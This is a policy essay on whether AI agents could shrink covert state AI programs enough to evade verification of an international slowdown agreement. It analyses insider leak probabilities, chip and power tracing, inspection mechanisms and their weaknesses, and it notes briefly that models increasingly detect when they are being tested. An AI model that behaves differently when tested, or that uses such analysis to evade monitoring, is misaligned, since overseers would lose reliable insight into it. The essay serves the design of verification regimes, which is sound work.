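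The experts a project still needs may also be the hardest to find. A project with 500 people would employ a tenth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. If it shrank to 50 people, all as good as the 150 whom David Luan would trust with a huge computing budget, it would need a third of the world's supply. A covert program could probably accept less exceptional people, but reducing headcount doesn't make recruiting proportionally easier.

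The minimum number of experts needed would fall to zero if AI became better than people at every research task. A commenter makes this point in the online discussion *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, in reply to the objection that tasks which are hard to automate will limit the gains from AI. The commenter accepts that a shortage of computing power could still be a major limit. An Automated Coder would therefore reduce the number of engineers a covert program had to find, but only something like a Superhuman AI Researcher would let it manage without experts.

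### An illustration of speed

OpenAI's figures allow a rough illustration of how fast the share could rise. Its agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks went from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. A success rate cannot keep doubling, so it makes more sense to extend the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate:

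odds = 0.30 × 2.85^(t/7)

where t is the number of months since March 2026. The success rate would reach 90 percent, or odds of 9, around February 2028. It would take another 16 months, until about June 2029, to reach 99 percent.

This calculation rests on two data points, and a small error in either would move the date a lot, so it is not a forecast. An October rate of 40 percent would have given September 2028, and a rate of 52 percent would have given September 2027. Part of the rise may also come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents.

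The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. An agent that succeeded at 90 percent of them would be doing less than 90 percent of OpenAI's research, because researchers would still decide what to work on and do the tasks they had not delegated. A real program's headcount would probably fall more slowly than this trend suggests.

### How far behind a covert program would be

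The forecasts describe the best models inside a leading company. A covert program would usually have to wait until an equivalent model was on sale, and then until someone released one it could download. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on February 24 and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. Open-weight models are another three to eight months behind. If a leading company had a Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027, a covert program might get something similar between late 2027 and spring 2028.

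The wait could be longer, because a company with such an AI would progress faster and its rivals might not be able to keep up. It could also be much shorter for a state good at espionage. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model's weights.

A six-month lag only delays what a covert program can do while AI keeps improving, but the lag becomes permanent if an agreement stops the improvement. Suppose the share of work agents can do followed the trend in the illustration, and an agreement froze all models in February 2028. The leading companies' agents could do 90 percent of the work, so a 500-person project would need 50 experts. A covert program with agents from six months earlier could automate only 79 percent and would need about 107 experts.

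An earlier agreement would leave the secret program much worse off. If the freeze came in October 2026, the same program would need about 370 experts. It could lower that number by improving its agents in secret, but that work would require some of the experts it lacks.

*AI 2040*, which describes a slowdown called Plan A, also treats the starting date as very important. One of its authors told a reader that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts once coding is automated or later. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point. The author thought the prospects for containing covert projects were very good with that timing, and even better with an earlier start.

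Governments have little time to make such a deal if the group's own forecasts are right. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would probably mean an Automated Coder by then, so a deal that started a year earlier would have to start almost immediately or should already be in force. Governments would have until mid-2027 on Kokotajlo's April median forecast and until mid-2029 on Lifland's. They have not begun to negotiate an agreement like Plan A, and negotiating one would take time.

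### What would show that the limit is eroding

Several developments would help to show which forecasts are closer to the truth for a covert program.

| What to watch | Sign of faster erosion | Sign of slower erosion |
|---|---|---|
| The least automated jobs | Agents' success at writing model-serving code rises far above 25 percent | It stays low while other jobs improve |
| New methods | Agents invent training methods that beat the best published ones | They mostly combine known techniques |
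| Who succeeds with agents | Teams without frontier experience train strong models | Only former staff of leading companies do |
| Speedups at other companies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind find speedups like Anthropic's | Anthropic's speedup shrinks once analysts account for experiment compute |
| Downloadable models | Open-weight models choose experiments as well as experts do | The gap with closed models widens, or Chinese companies stop publishing their best models |
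| Hiring | Leading companies keep up their pace with far fewer researchers | They keep competing for senior researchers |

The success of teams without frontier experience would be the most direct evidence that the need for experts is falling, because the other signs mostly come from companies that already have experts. Changes in hiring would be harder to interpret, since a company might cut staff to save money or keep senior researchers to stop a rival from hiring them.

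Public tests may become less useful as agents improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Company data could fill part of the gap, but the redactions in METR's assessment suggest that the public may see little of it. Governments that want to use these signs to time an agreement would need their own access to the companies' records.

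## Whether a program with fewer people is harder to detect

A covert program that used AI agents in place of most of its researchers would have fewer people who could reveal it. That would probably make it harder to detect, but how much harder depends on how likely each insider is to talk, and estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The program would still need chips, electricity, buildings and people to maintain them.

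### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each of n insiders has the same chance p of exposing the program in a given year, and one person's chance does not depend on anybody else's. The program survives the year only if all n people keep the secret, so:

chance of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 percent, as in the earlier illustration of the talent limit, cutting the staff from 500 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of exposure from about 99 to 39 percent. Over five years, however, a program of 50 people would have a 92 percent chance of exposure, and even one with five people would have a 22 percent chance.

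*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year, from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 0.0004 to 0.0245 percent a year.

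| Yearly chance that each person exposes the program | 500 people, one year | 50 people, one year | 500 people, ten years | 50 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (assumed) | 99% | 39% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 0.0245 percent (Grimes's highest) | 12% | 1.2% | 71% | 12% |
| 0.0004 percent (Grimes's lowest) | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.2% |

At Grimes's lowest estimate of how likely each person is to leak, the staff of even a 500-person program are unlikely to expose it, so replacing people with AI agents would hardly improve its secrecy. If each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, somebody would almost certainly expose the program within ten years, whether it had 500 people or 50. A smaller staff helps most between these extremes. Going from 500 people to 50 lowers the chance of exposure by as much as 70 percentage points if the larger program could expect two or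 three leaks in its lifetime.

### How likely insiders are to talk

Grimes intended the estimates as lower bounds and counted insiders generously. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff of about 30,000, though far fewer people knew of the program. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that an agency's size has little to do with how many of its employees could learn a particular secret.

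The result depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have known. Grimes assumed that 500 people at the FBI knew about the forensic problems, but only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the same method gives a p of about 0.4 percent. A program with 500 people would then have an 89 percent chance of exposure each year, and one with 50 people would have a 20 percent chance.

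Hagen also points out a bias in the other direction. As with the weapons programs, the sample leaves out secrets that held, so p could be lower. Grimes agrees this is possible but thinks the generous head counts more than make up for it.

According to a critic whom Hagen cites, the people who revealed the secret in all three cases were employees who had come across the scheme but had not taken part in it. Inspectors looking for a covert AI program should therefore also listen to people who work near it.

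### Where the model goes wrong

Insiders' decisions to talk are correlated, because they all live under the same government and security service. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a state has vetted and frightened its staff so well that nobody talks, and that otherwise each person has a 2 percent chance of talking each year. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the yearly chance of exposure is now 50 percent for 500 people and 32 percent for 50, so a smaller staff makes much less difference. This may partly explain why the Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for so long despite its size.

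The value of p also depends on who the insiders are. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons for reporting. A state would therefore want recruits who believed in the work, and it could choose and watch 50 people more carefully than 500. But each member of a small team would know more, so a single defector could tell inspectors more. The 30 cases come from public lists of notable whistleblowers and may not represent people in secret state programs.

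The model is also memoryless, a term from Grimes's later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In the model, someone who has kept the secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it next year as a newcomer. In reality, loyalty can fade, and people who leave a program still know about it. A program that used automation to shrink from 500 people to 50 would have 450 former members, some perhaps angry at losing their jobs. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups that change in size. In the corrected version, the chance that a secret has come out never falls, even as the people who know it die.

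Agents would therefore do more to keep a program secret if it started small than if it shrank. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the risk of leaks cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to add members. Few projects on the scale of frontier AI have been able to stay small, but one that began after agents could do most of the work might.

### What stays visible when staff shrink

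Researchers are only some of the people who would know about a secret data center. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list others who would have information about one:

- officials who order or coordinate the work
- people who defeat other inspection measures, for example by diverting chips
- construction, maintenance and security workers
- suppliers of chips, energy and equipment
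- engineers who design and set up the cluster
- finance, procurement and legal staff

Agents could do much of the researchers' work and some of the paperwork, but they could not lay cables or replace failed chips. Suppose a program has 350 researchers and engineers and 150 support staff, and agents reduce the first group to 35. The total falls from 500 to 185. If p, each person's yearly chance of exposing the program, is 1 percent, the program's yearly chance of exposure falls only from 99 to 84 percent. The split between the two groups is invented, but support staff could easily outnumber researchers and engineers after such a cut.

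Many of these workers would not know what the data center was for, and a state could tell them it was an ordinary commercial project. But if an agreement required states to declare their large clusters, a worker would not need to know a data center's purpose to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check the relevant parts of their employer's declarations. An electrician who did this could notice that a building was missing.

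Chips also leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since about 100,000 chips would be enough for a serious program.

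A cluster's power use may also reveal it. If each H100, with its share of cooling and networking, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 of them need 14 megawatts and 100,000 need 140. A state could plausibly pass off the smaller load as a factory's, but the larger one would be harder to explain. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that large clusters depend on a concentrated semiconductor supply chain, so investigators can trace purchases.

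This physical evidence limits how much secrecy a program can gain by cutting staff. If q is the yearly chance that chips, power, construction or purchases expose the program, whoever works there, then:

chance of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

Suppose the chance of detecting a program by means other than its staff (q) is 20 percent, and the chance that any one person exposes it (p) is 1 percent. Cutting the staff from 50 people to 5 then lowers the total chance of detection from 52 to 24 percent. Removing the last five people would lower it only to 20 percent. The agents that replaced the staff would also need chips to run on, which would tend to raise q.

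### How automation affects 28 ways to catch cheaters

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that states obey restrictions on AI research, and groups them by target: covert projects, declared organizations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Automation would affect these mechanisms in three broad ways.

| Likely effect of automation | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Weaker, because they work mainly through people (9) | Whistleblowing; interviews; polygraphs and other lie detection; sting operations; leaders' public insistence on compliance; compliance statements from several employees; education for researchers; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces |
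| Mixed or little changed (7) | Intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; international search warrants and inspections; resident auditors; review of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping |
| More important, because they target chips, code or AI models (12) | AI-assisted code review; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; tests for unexplained gains in AI capabilities; review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models; preventing the development of research-capable models; preventing their spread; protecting algorithms and data |

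Scher does not divide the mechanisms this way, and some could go in more than one row. A sting that offers researchers jobs in a fake secret laboratory would catch fewer people if real secret laboratories stopped hiring, but a sting aimed at chip dealers would work as well as before. Technicians and suppliers could still blow the whistle.

More mechanisms strengthen than weaken, but this is limited reassurance because five of the eight mechanisms Scher lists for finding covert projects are in the first row. Only international inspections and the two kinds of intelligence gathering hold up better. Most of the mechanisms in the last row work on chips, models or organizations that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find covert projects.

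Checks on declared chips could still hinder a covert program. A state with a small hidden cluster might develop a new training method there and then want to use it on a much larger declared cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the training code could notice the undisclosed method. A state might also want to run its research agents on declared chips to save the hidden ones for experiments. Software could search the agents' inputs and outputs for forbidden research, though users might disguise the work. Running agents takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

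### Monitoring AI instead of people

Scher argues that automation both helps and hurts inspectors. AI models are trivially easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, particularly small models that run on consumer hardware. Unlike a scientist, a copied model has no career, colleagues or travel history. But intensively monitoring AI models raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensively monitoring people.

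For the legal half of this argument, Scher relies on *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of American law. It concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers academic AI research and probably commercial research too. If the government classified research to stop its publication, courts would presume this unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Model weights are probably not protected, and an AI model has no speech rights of its own. The government could therefore restrict the release of models more easily than the publication of ideas.

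The legal advantage is smaller when a person and an AI model work together. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people use language models to write, and reading a researcher's exchanges with an agent also means monitoring the researcher. Monitoring would be easiest to justify for agents that work alone for days, as they would in a heavily automated program.

For covert programs, the difficulty of finding copies of a model matters more than the legal advantage. American constitutional law affects how easily the United States can police its own companies, but it does not help anyone find a model running in a hidden data center abroad. Easier monitoring would mainly help prevent lawful laboratories from assisting a covert program and declared chips from being used in one.

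### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose several independent ways of checking compliance, so that an agreement would not depend on any single one. Their scheme has six layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with spot checks that repeat part of the declared work.
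4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence activities.

Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so if one fails, the others should still catch a violation. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it about 1.6 percent of the time. Without one of the layers, the remaining five would all miss it about 3 percent of the time, so the scheme would still work well.

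Automation would weaken the last three layers at once, because they all depend on what people know. If each of those three missed 80 percent of violations instead of 50, all six layers together would miss about 6 percent. That might still deter cheating. But without the three technical layers, the three weakened layers would miss about 51 percent.

The technical layers are not ready, and according to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. Companies might have to replace insecure chips or install millions of sensors. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology and could start soon. Governments that signed an agreement in the next few years would therefore rely most on whistleblowers and interviews, which are the layers that AI agents weaken.

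Baker and colleagues recognize that automation could reduce the number of people involved, but they expect some leaders, builders, maintenance workers and human overseers to remain. They also note that capable agents could improve the technical layers. The need for people would also protect those layers, because a state that wanted to tamper with the security features in its chips might need hardware security specialists, who are scarce. One academic they interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students.

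The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It might miss a smaller project, such as one running a copied model on a few hundred chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would be reliable with so few people involved. A small project could also fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only the chip features and network taps might work, and both require inspectors to know where the chips are. A cheating state would look for the weakest part of the scheme, so better checks on declared data centers would help little if inspectors can't track undeclared chips well.

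### Policy responses and their costs

Governments could make it easier for the remaining insiders to report a secret program. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit, and would treat retaliation against them as a violation. Credible information from them could lead to an inspection of a suspected site. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on regular visits to a building that inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who has reported something. Whistleblower programs should include electricians, chip suppliers and accountants as well as researchers. These programs cost little and intrude little on anyone's privacy, but offering rewards can encourage false accusations.

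Tracking chips is more expensive and requires states to give up more secrecy. Daley compares it with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would have provided some reassurance but also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Records of how a country uses its AI chips could similarly reveal military work or a company's methods. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations but also help them extract more secrets from the same records, so a state might share less.

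A more direct response is to limit how good lawful AI models may become at AI research. In Scher's example, code may make up at most 5 percent of a model's training data, and the finished model must score below a set level on tests of AI research. A limit like this would keep cheaters from obtaining research-capable agents by preventing anyone from building them lawfully. It would also make AI much less useful for ordinary programming, because the same skills are useful for both.

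The threshold would be hard to enforce because no test can yet show the upper limit of what a model can do, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. It would also come too late for models that states have already downloaded. Governments could instead let companies build such models but restrict their release. That would cost the economy less, but Scher doubts that company security can stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights.

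The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a milder approach in August. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to identify in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research, protection against AI misuse, or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not yet ask anyone to commit to this shift.

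Several of IFP's 23 recommendations would help governments see how fast the need for experts is falling. It asks AI companies to publish:

- how their employment of research staff and their use of AI are changing
- how often people review or correct the agents' work, for each type of task
- how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones

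IFP would keep this disclosure voluntary. It supports legal requirements only for information about risk management, such as safety plans, incident reports and the rules companies train their models to follow. It also supports protection for whistleblowers. Companies could therefore withhold the figures most useful for timing an agreement. A mandate would give governments more reliable data but require companies to hand over more commercially sensitive information.

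Transparency at lawful companies does not reveal a secret program. To find one, IFP recommends more intelligence work on foreign AI development, including on Chinese AI companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems, and ways for American agencies to monitor computing without another state's cooperation. It also proposes a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data center. These investments could speed up development of the technical layers that Baker and colleagues consider unready. But spying on another country's researchers could make that country less willing to cooperate.

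Governments would also have to protect the public from abuse by inspectors. Scher warns that officials could misuse several of the 28 mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The risk is greatest for measures that track individual researchers, which are also among those that become less useful as AI agents take over the work.

Publishing the data IFP asks for could also help a state cheat by showing it which jobs in a covert program it could leave to agents. IFP considers the risk manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the technical facts. A state without a frontier AI company would learn more from the data.
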